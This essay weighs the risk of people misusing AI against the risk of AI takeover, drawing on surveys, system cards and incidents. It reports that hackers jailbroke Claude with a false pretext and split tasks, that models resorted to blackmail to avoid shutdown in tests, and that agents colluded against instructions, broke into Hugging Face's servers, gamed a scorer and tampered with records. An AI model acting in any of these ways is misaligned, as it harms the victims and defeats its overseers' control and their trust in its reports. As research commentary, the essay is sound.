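Nielsen worries about both misuse and rogue AI, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat control of AI as the fundamental question. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that such technologies exist. Candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones and which immune systems might fail to recognise.

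If there is a recipe, superintelligence might find it quickly, and some people would use it. Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people but had limited success. Nielsen considers the cult more competent than many other groups that have wanted to end the world, and part of his worry is that superintelligence could make such groups far more competent.

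A superintelligence might refuse to help with misuse, but Nielsen doesn't expect every system to refuse. Militaries and some open-source developers won't want a model that withholds dangerous truths, and removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. One well-behaved system therefore offers little protection if someone else can build or buy another that will help.

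Nielsen also argues that much alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because companies can sell AI more easily when it does what customers want. The table above can illustrate this. Suppose alignment research raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, but also makes AI so profitable that the world moves from the weaker kind to the more powerful kind. The chance of takeover stays at 3%, and the chance of a power grab rises from 2.5% to 18.5%. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on alignment research causing the whole jump in capability. If companies would have built the more powerful AI anyway, the same research cuts the risk of takeover from 15% to 3%.

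Nielsen's larger claim depends on whether the world is vulnerable, which nobody knows. He describes a long exchange with an acquaintance who thinks it extremely unlikely, and he admits that neither of them can prove what they suspect. Obedient AI might also help people design vaccines or catch terrorists. Nielsen accepts that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose, but he doubts that institutions could adapt fast enough to superintelligence, and some weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If he is right, people who expect alignment to succeed still have reason to worry about misuse.

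### If harmful use comes first

Some people who fear misuse argue that it will come first. AI improves step by step, they say, and people will use each new system for harm as soon as they get it, long before any system can take over. On this view, an estimate of takeover risk applies only if humanity gets through the earlier period.

Misuse could prevent a takeover by ending AI progress first, but this lowers the risk less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 15% chance of takeover if humanity reaches superintelligence. If there is a 10% chance that misuse prevents humanity from getting that far, the risk of takeover falls only to 13.5%. The risk would fall below 5% only if there were more than a two-in-three chance that misuse stopped the development of superintelligence. An attack that killed a million people wouldn't necessarily stop development, though it might frighten governments into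 banning it.

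## Whether misuse needs less capable AI than takeover does

People who expect misuse to come before takeover usually reason that a criminal can do damage with fairly modest AI. A fraudster needs only a model that writes convincing emails, while overpowering humanity would take a far more capable one. If AI is close to the ability that misuse requires but far from what takeover requires, someone can fear misuse and dismiss takeover without assuming that machines will behave well. Whether this answers the pessimists depends on how far apart the two levels are and on whether AI will ever reach the higher one.

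### What AI would need to do without people

In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a February 2026 essay that Asia Times republished, Noah Smith describes what AI would need for a takeover. He argues that it could safely dispense with humanity only if it controlled everything that goes into making more AI, including mining and refining minerals, making chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. Robots are still fairly crude, so he expects AI to depend on human labour for years. He also thinks it would need better long-term memory to survive permanently on its own.

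This high bar applies to replacing people, which is harder than killing them. A system that didn't care about its own survival could cause a catastrophe without owning any mines. Smith himself imagines AI disabling the software in the world's tractors, which would take no robots. He ranks that scenario low for a different reason. So many companies make AI that if one system went rogue, people could probably use another to repair the damage. He admits that the systems might collude, or that the rogue one might lock people out.

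A system that did aim to survive could also pay human miners and engineers for a while, if it had money, and few of them would need to know that they worked for an AI. It would then have to keep enough people alive and cooperative to run the mines. So Smith's supply chain argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon exterminate humanity on purpose, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could soon lose control of it.

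The bioweapon scenario that Smith fears most also requires very capable AI. In 2023 he thought that language models could only talk, so the worst they could do was teach or persuade someone. By 2026 he had seen them write and run software. He now imagines a near future where robots do most of the work in virology laboratories. A terrorist jailbreaks a model that is almost state of the art, has it design 100 viruses, and tells it to hack into the world's virology laboratories and produce them. The terrorist contributes little besides the intent, and a system that could carry out this order could do much the same thing unasked. The scenario therefore doesn't show that misuse needs much less capable AI than takeover does.

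Smith says he doesn't know whether any of this is possible. Belshaw, in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, prefers the judgement of Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and disputes Smith's claim. If Wilke is right, catastrophic misuse is harder than Smith thinks. That is reassuring about terrorists, but the reply to the pessimists depends on misuse needing much less capable AI than takeover does, and Wilke's view narrows that gap.

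### Smith's genie and Smith's god

In an interview with Shapira, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith says he expects AI to develop in the order "Chatbot, genie, God". A genie is extremely intelligent and can act by itself, but has no will or stable aims of its own. He puts the chance that people will use a genie to destroy civilisation or humanity at about 10%. He still puts the chance that a godlike superintelligence acting on its own will cause extinction at around 0.1%, and the chance that it will cause civilisation to collapse at around 1%.

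He worries about the genie first because it would arrive first, but he worries little about the god because he thinks a superintelligence would have very little reason to kill anyone. In the essay, he expects an AI advanced enough to control the physical world to understand that peaceful coexistence is the better long-term bet, because smarter humans and richer societies tend to be more peaceful.

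That argument is weakest at the level of AI ability where Smith needs it most. Trade gives people a reason to keep the peace when each side has something the other wants. Smith himself says that a system with its own mines and robot factories would no longer need people. He compares such a system to the European settlers in America, who belonged to richer societies than the Native Americans and took their land anyway.

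His figures are also closer to the pessimists' than they look. He gives 1% to a collapse caused by superintelligence and 10% to misuse, so he could consistently believe that AI capable enough for such catastrophes has up to a 10% chance (1% divided by 10%) of bringing down civilisation by itself. Joseph Carlsmith's estimates imply about the same danger.

Smith's 10% estimate for misuse is rough. He told Shapira that he asked several AI models, which started at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them until they reached 10%. He also relied on a 2023 study in which forecasts clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people should act as if the higher group was right.

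### Five harms compared

Fraud requires the least AI capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a criminal who uses AI to find an employee's personal details on social media and write a message that tricks him into giving up his password. No single step is malicious. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so an ordinary model is enough for this kind of fraud.

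A biological attack needs several kinds of ability that aren't usually found together. Transformer distinguishes language models, which can explain procedures and help when something goes wrong, from biological design tools, which can, for example, predict a protein's shape. Its reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in one of these tools and understood little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start operating such tools for people within a few years, which would partly remove this obstacle.

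The attacker also has to spread whatever he makes. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. Its members punctured plastic bags of liquid sarin with umbrella tips and let it leak onto the floor. The attack might have killed hundreds or thousands if they had released the sarin as an aerosol, as the cult first planned. Most tests of AI and biological weapons cover laboratory work, and researchers know less about how much AI would help with the rest of an attack.

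| Harm | What the AI has to do | What people still have to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | Choose targets and write convincing messages | A criminal, and a way to collect the money |
| Cyberattack by an agent | Find a weakness and get through many steps without help | The order to attack, and access to computers |
| Help with a bioweapon | Explain laboratory work and correct mistakes | Materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to spread the pathogen |
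| Coup in which AI replaces most supporters | Fight, govern and put down resistance | A leader, usually with an official position |
| Takeover that lasts | Defeat human opposition and eventually run its own supply chain | Nothing willingly, in the end |

These harms require different skills, so they don't fall on a single scale of intelligence. A system could be superb at hacking and still be of little use to someone who keeps contaminating his cell cultures. The table does show a wide gap in required capability between fraud and takeover, but hardly any between takeover and a coup in which machines do the work of an army and a civil service.

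### Where capability stands in late 2026

AI outscored many human experts on virology tests some time ago. Smith's essay in Asia Times cites a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting on which PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. Some of the 153 novices used language models from mid-2025, and the rest worked without them. The core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. If the two groups were about the same size, that is four people and five people respectively.

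A written test can't measure the practical skill laboratory work takes, and it doesn't show whether a novice can get an expert answer from a model during a long, confusing task. The trial is therefore much better evidence about beginners than any exam score. But a trial this size can easily miss a modest benefit when nearly everyone in both groups fails. It is also weak evidence about people who already have some training, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

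Progress has been much faster in work that AI can do entirely on a computer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer than 16 hours.

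The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested attacks on simulated networks. In September 2026 it reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Nobody had asked either model to carry out the attack, so the results bear on the models' propensity to attack as well as their ability.

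These results support the reply to the pessimists less than one might expect. The most commonly cited misuse, a novice starting a plague, requires manual skill, equipment and practice, and the best trial found no clear benefit from AI in that work. AI is improving fastest at long computer tasks, which a misaligned agent would also rely on. AI might therefore become able to cause serious harm on its own in some areas before it can turn a novice into a competent virologist.

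The figures do support the claim that takeover requires more reliable AI than crime does. A ransomware gang can run an agent a hundred times and profit from a single success. A system that is secretly working against its developer may get caught the first time it slips, and the developer can then retrain it or shut it down. An agent that finishes a long task half the time is reliable enough for the gang, but far too unreliable for a plot with dozens of steps. Even a ten-step plot would succeed only about once in a thousand attempts if each step had a 50% chance of success and allowed no second try.

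That calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because a capable agent can recover from many mistakes and reliability tends to improve with ability. It still supports the selective view better than Smith's point about mines does, because a system can begin a takeover without mines but has to avoid discovery.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position from a different premise. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they can't say that AI will never be capable enough. Instead, they deny that capability turns into power by itself. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

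The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines power as the ability to change one's environment. It describes a loss of control in which capable AI systems first acquire power and then use it against human interests. Alignment research tries to ensure that powerful systems don't have goals that would lead them to do this. The essay instead recommends preventing systems from becoming powerful. Companies can do this by auditing and monitoring their systems, giving them only the access they need, and installing the software equivalent of a circuit breaker.

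They also think ordinary caution will slow everything down. Hospitals have good reason not to hand over decisions quickly, since one widely used tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings around it. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Mounk quotes Narayanan as saying that "so many bottlenecks" lie between rising capability and its effects, good or bad, and that these effects will take decades.

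Their answer to the paperclip thought experiment follows from this. Suppose someone sends a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners will switch it off and redesign it. A system that takes orders too literally will fail in small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones. They regard deception, where a system behaves well only until it has power, as an important but ordinary engineering problem, and point out that testers have an advantage because they can look inside the system.

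This argument is persuasive about power that people hand over deliberately. It also explains why its proponents can fear misuse more than misalignment, since the caution that restrains hospitals doesn't restrain criminals, who don't need an ethics committee's approval. However, an AI system can take power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's network without permission, even though no institution would have trusted them with that access.

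Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that escapes and copies itself. They expect the defences that protect infrastructure against criminals to protect it against misaligned AI as well, which is reasonable because such an agent would exploit much the same weaknesses. But in autumn 2026 they gave a discouraging account of those defences in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that cybersecurity has no culture of modelling catastrophic risks. Lloyd's of London doesn't insure against severe state-backed attacks, because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb.

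Long before the recent attacks, Narayanan was teaching undergraduates that cascading failures could bring down nearly the whole internet for a long time. The essay treats Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet as somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. It expresses equal concern about pandemics. A 2019 report warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing for it would cost most countries a dollar or two per person each year. Yet governments have carried out only a minority of the recommendations that expert panels have made since 2009.

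In both cases, Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as amplifying a weakness that already existed. On this basis they accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they reject existential risk from AI. That isn't quite the same as accepting misuse risk and rejecting misalignment risk. A swarm of agents that brought down the internet would exploit the same weakness whether or not a criminal was directing it. Their view makes better sense as a claim about severity, that AI might cause terrible damage with or without human orders but people and institutions would survive and recover.

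Another reason they give for treating catastrophic misalignment differently is that it is by far the most "speculative" risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then settled the question. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement today would show whether a war will happen.

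AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, rejects this distinction between kinds of uncertainty. A single fact, such as whether a leader intends to invade a neighbour, could also settle much of the uncertainty about nuclear war. And Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, though research might show that it does not. This is a good objection. There may still be a difference of degree, since people have long fought wars, but that argument would rest on history rather than on the kind of uncertainty involved.

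### Whether the higher bar only means a delay

A pessimist's most obvious argument is that AI that has passed one level of ability will probably pass the next. If, for example, misuse became possible in 2027 and takeover in 2040, someone estimating the risks up to 2035 could reasonably fear only misuse, but their estimates for the whole century should be quite different.

Smith largely concedes this. In the Noahpinion version of his essay, he even expects AI to eventually become clever enough to get around any physical safeguards. His low estimate of the long-run risk of takeover therefore depends almost entirely on his belief that superintelligence will be peaceful.

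AI Futures Project doesn't accept that the delay will be long. It expects AI to begin improving itself between 2027 and 2035, which would make today's lists of what AI can't do irrelevant. It also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis detector, while its doctors start using ChatGPT on their own. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

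Those figures are less damaging than they appear. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is taking advice without giving up any power, and Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that people would try AI quickly. They cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

AI Futures Project has a stronger argument when it says that only a few adopters matter, which in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so we can infer little about them from the caution of hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the institution whose weapons would be most useful to a misaligned system.

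The two sides also disagree about whether AI will ever far outperform people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, partly because chance limits how well anyone can do. AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. Human forecasters have improved since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually good ones, put them in teams and gave them better tools. AI Futures Project admits that forecasting may be a well-chosen example, with less room for improvement than most fields.

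Control will be harder if AI does get that far ahead. AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, and that they might work indefinitely if it never advances much further. But it compares using them against far more capable systems to using ordinary computer security against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password keeps out a petty criminal, but an organisation targeted by a spy agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, which corresponds to alignment in this comparison.

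A delay can still be very valuable, because it could make takeover less likely as well as later. Developers could use ten extra years to learn how to inspect a model's goals, and governments could use them to secure laboratories and power stations. But people have to use the time, and someone who has dismissed the danger has little reason to. AI Futures Project adds that even if the crisis is decades away, "it will be a problem for our children". That is a reason to prepare, though it doesn't show that the crisis will come.

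Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what happens after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. Their essay is therefore an argument that nobody can usefully plan yet for a takeover in the more distant future, not evidence against one.

### Whether capability really divides the two camps

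If people disagreed about takeover because they disagreed about how capable AI will become, sceptics and pessimists should give very different forecasts of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute examined this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants were experts, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. The median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

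Yet their forecasts of capability were almost the same. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 was 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of capability gives a rough idea of how dangerous it thinks such AI would be, about 23% for the concerned and 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore remains when both sides assume such AI will exist.

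The sceptics could still think that takeover requires AI well beyond human performance, and that such AI won't arrive by 2100. The two groups' estimates for this century differed by a factor of more than 150, but they were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population and very low wellbeing. The medians were then 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The wider question covers much more than misaligned AI, however, so the sceptics didn't necessarily share the concerned group's view of takeover.

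In Field's survey of ordinary AI researchers, by contrast, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the average ratings show where safety researchers and academics differ.

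| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This kind of AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |

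The groups disagree a good deal about capability and even more about whether people could switch AI off, but surprisingly little about whether it will have goals of its own, which is supposed to be the central issue. Many academics seem to expect AI with a will to survive, but think that it is a long way off and that somebody will be able to unplug it. For them, the reply about capability is sincere and important.

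The comparison is fragile because safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Field also didn't ask separately about misuse and takeover, so the survey can't show how many people hold the selective view. At least one respondent clearly does, writing that the most pressing current risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI destroying humanity.

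In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a larger survey that covered risks separately, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The group asked 2,778 researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and the same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A powerful system with badly set goals was also on the list, but it wasn't among the five scenarios that worried the researchers most.

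Researchers tend to be more concerned about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI. The survey doesn't include their reasons, and greater concern doesn't necessarily mean they think misuse is more likely, since someone may worry less about a disaster because it would come later. Most respondents hadn't dismissed the worst outcomes either. Field notes that roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results from progress in AI.

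These studies are consistent if views about how capable AI will become explain disagreement about risk among some groups but not others. Many AI researchers doubt that anything like superintelligence is near, and that doubt affects how they judge the risk. People who have spent weeks arguing about the subject often agree that very capable AI is coming but disagree about what it will do, or about how well humanity will defend itself, so proving to them that AI is more capable than they thought wouldn't change their view of the risk much.

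### Who can rely on the difference

The reply works best for someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, or expects it only in the very distant future. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, for example, accepts that people could use AI to design deadly new viruses, but says that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea that AI will exceed human intelligence and take over. Cal Newport holds much the same view. Pessimists can argue that these people are wrong about the technology, but not that believing AI could help people design deadly viruses commits them to believing it could take over.

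People who fear a virus made with AI but not an AI takeover have to be careful about what role they expect AI to play in the attack. Advising a trained biologist takes far less ability than a takeover, but most of that difference disappears if AI designs the pathogen, breaks into the laboratory and runs the equipment. Someone who fears that kind of attack can still doubt that AI could rule the world afterwards, but AI wouldn't need to rule the world to kill most people.

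The reply doesn't help someone who expects superintelligence within a couple of decades and only thinks that terrorists will use AI to cause a catastrophe before then. Yann LeCun comes close to this position. He has been optimistic about reaching human-level AI within ten years, so to dismiss takeover he has to rely on his hopes for safer engineering, not on the limits of today's models.

The argument that misuse needs less capable AI than takeover also fails for people who fear a coup in which machines replace nearly all of a ruler's supporters. They can't consistently say that AI will never be capable of taking over, because in the coup they fear, AI takes over on someone's behalf.

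## What the behaviour of current models shows about each risk

A person who expects very capable AI within a couple of decades can still worry about misuse but dismiss takeover, and can claim that the behaviour of current models supports this view. Spies and criminals already misuse AI models, while the models mostly do what people tell them.

The pessimists' argument lacks a premise about propensity, meaning whether models are inclined to do harm unasked. Current models' good behaviour so far is some evidence that they aren't. The strength of this evidence depends on what the models have had the chance to do and on whether more capable models will resemble them.

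### The claim that AI is easy to control

Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, made an early version of this case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They called human extinction from AI "a tail risk worth considering" and put its probability at 1%, as Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope compare controlling AI with controlling people. An employer can't look inside an employee's head and has no say in most of what happens to him, whereas developers can inspect every number in a neural network, choose everything it sees during training and adjust its workings directly. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose adds that they can also cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state. Belrose and Pope expect each generation of controllable AI to help people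 control the next.

Belrose and Pope count even jailbreaks in their favour, because a human is getting the model to do what he wants, though most people see a jailbreak as a failure of control. The researcher Sam Marks objects that the developer wanted a model that would keep refusing no matter what anyone typed, and didn't get one. But he accepts that the attacker succeeded. That is enough for the selective view, which holds that the danger comes from whoever is giving the orders.

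Marks's more serious objection is that developers reward answers that look good to human evaluators, so a model that fooled the evaluators would also score well. Training can favour deceiving the evaluators only once a model is clever enough to get away with it. Models might therefore behave better for years and then start deceiving people quite suddenly.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raises a related doubt about using each generation to control the next. He thinks this would work if every generation were properly aligned, but might not if developers had only stopped each generation from doing harm. In his counterexample, every system smarter than humans is deceptive, and each works honestly until its tasks become too hard for people to check.

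Belrose replies that her arguments don't depend on future AI resembling a language model, as long as developers can still adjust its workings directly. Being able to do this helps, but only if developers can tell what needs adjusting. The chatbots of 2023 also had little opportunity to do damage, so their good behaviour was weaker evidence than agents' behaviour would be.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

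When AI companies release a major model, they now publish a system card that describes the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the selective view, since Anthropic employs some of the people who worry most about misalignment.

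In the card, Anthropic expresses more concern about misuse. It treats the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones, and has added safeguards for that reason. It also tested the model as an agent without the extra protections in customers' versions, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

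In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument for the misalignment rating depends on models' propensities, what they can do, and how well people can stop them. Anthropic claims that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. It considers it "very unlikely" that they have severe misalignment that shows up in all situations and is unknown to its staff. If they do, it thinks its defences are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

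A pessimist about later AI systems could accept both Anthropic's low risk rating for Opus 5.5 and all of Redwood's guesses about takeover. Those guesses start with AI that speeds up AI research threefold, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet see even a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI.

The rating has also gone up. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, as "very low". Neither phrase corresponds to a published probability, so it's hard to say how large the change is. Anthropic is also assessing its own models, although a company trying to sell them would have little reason to raise its estimate of their danger without cause.

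### Spies who used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on organisations around the world. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and had divided the attack into tasks that each looked innocent on their own. Claude sometimes exaggerated its success, for example by reporting login details that didn't work.

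This is the kind of misuse that defenders of the selective view have in mind. People chose the victims and wanted their secrets, and an AI system did most of the work. Nothing in the case suggests that Claude would have spied on anyone without the hackers' instructions.

In this campaign, however, an agent carried out most of an attack on real targets. That does count against another common reassurance, that a model is only an adviser and can do nothing without a skilled human. The campaign is therefore evidence for the pessimists' claims about ability, but not about propensity. It was also espionage, which is very different from mass murder.

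### Bad code and bad advice

To study propensity, researchers have to test models without a user who intends harm. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues did this partly by accident in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for help and got code with a security flaw that nobody mentioned, then asked it about other subjects.

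On selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user in the examples had requested for a computer security class. Neither had this effect. The requested code had the same flaws as the code that did cause harm, so the harm seems to come from what the examples imply about whoever is answering. A model that learns to secretly add flaws to a stranger's program apparently also learns something more general about how to treat people.

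This is good evidence that training can produce broad misbehaviour that nobody intended, and that developers who test only the skill they are teaching could miss it. But the model first had to be trained on thousands of bad examples, and it is much easier for a model to say that AI should enslave people than to do it. The result also gives some reason for optimism, because good conduct might spread from narrow training in the same way.

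### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what models do as well as what they say. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where each could read and send email. In the best-known scenario, a model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon.

In one simulated test, models learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Instructions against such behaviour reduced the rate without eliminating it. The models behaved well when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with their assigned goal.

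Critics called the tests contrived, and Anthropic conceded much of this. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and it put the emails about the affair and the shutdown close together in the inbox. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might just be continuing the obvious plot. Anthropic also knew of no case in which a model had behaved this way in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s, when scientists read too much into striking anecdotes.

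So we can learn very little from the 96% figure about how often an office assistant will blackmail its boss. It does show that models from different companies will choose a harmful act under some conditions, without a malicious person telling them to. Even if the model is playing a part, an agent with access to real email could play the same part and cause real harm.

Another result makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's belief, because whatever made it suspect a test may also have made it more cautious. But if models behave better when they recognise a test, good results can't reassure a developer much.

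### Whether failures look like goals or like accidents

A takeover would need a system that kept working towards the same wrong end. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether the mistakes of current models look anything like that. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. A model that always gave the same wrong answer would have only bias, while one that gave a different wrong answer each time would have mostly variance. The researchers define incoherence as variance's share of the total:

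Incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody chose.

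That challenges MIRI's picture of AI as a chess program that never stops trying to win. However, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. In an invented example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although total error falls from 10 to 2. The measure also describes failures at tasks that people set, and a model could fail at those erratically while being consistent about something else.

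### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face combined a consistent aim with a lot of confusion. OpenAI had given each agent a problem from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agent had to break into a particular piece of software through a particular weakness and return a hidden string of characters, known as a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of these agents running on several models. An unreleased research model drove most of what followed.

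Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness couldn't be used to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without communicating with the others. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software service that all the agents shared. Others found it, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

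The agents quickly found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the automated scorer to check how they got their answers, so they spent much of their effort trying to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own chances but might help everyone else.

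Hugging Face became a target because it held private data related to the test. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online. By the next afternoon, hundreds of agents were attacking the company's servers, and METR estimates that about 700 took part in all. They included more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for at least four hours.

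METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions to the tasks. The accounts are compatible, since an agent could look for both, and in either case the purpose was to pass a test. The attack couldn't have improved their scores, because the agents already had the flags and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found them.

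Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One hesitated because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent took this as authorisation and continued. But some agents refused to join, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined also showed an interest in tampering with those records. About 7% succeeded on a small scale by making one command look like another. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. They also seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which is why investigators know so much about their motives.

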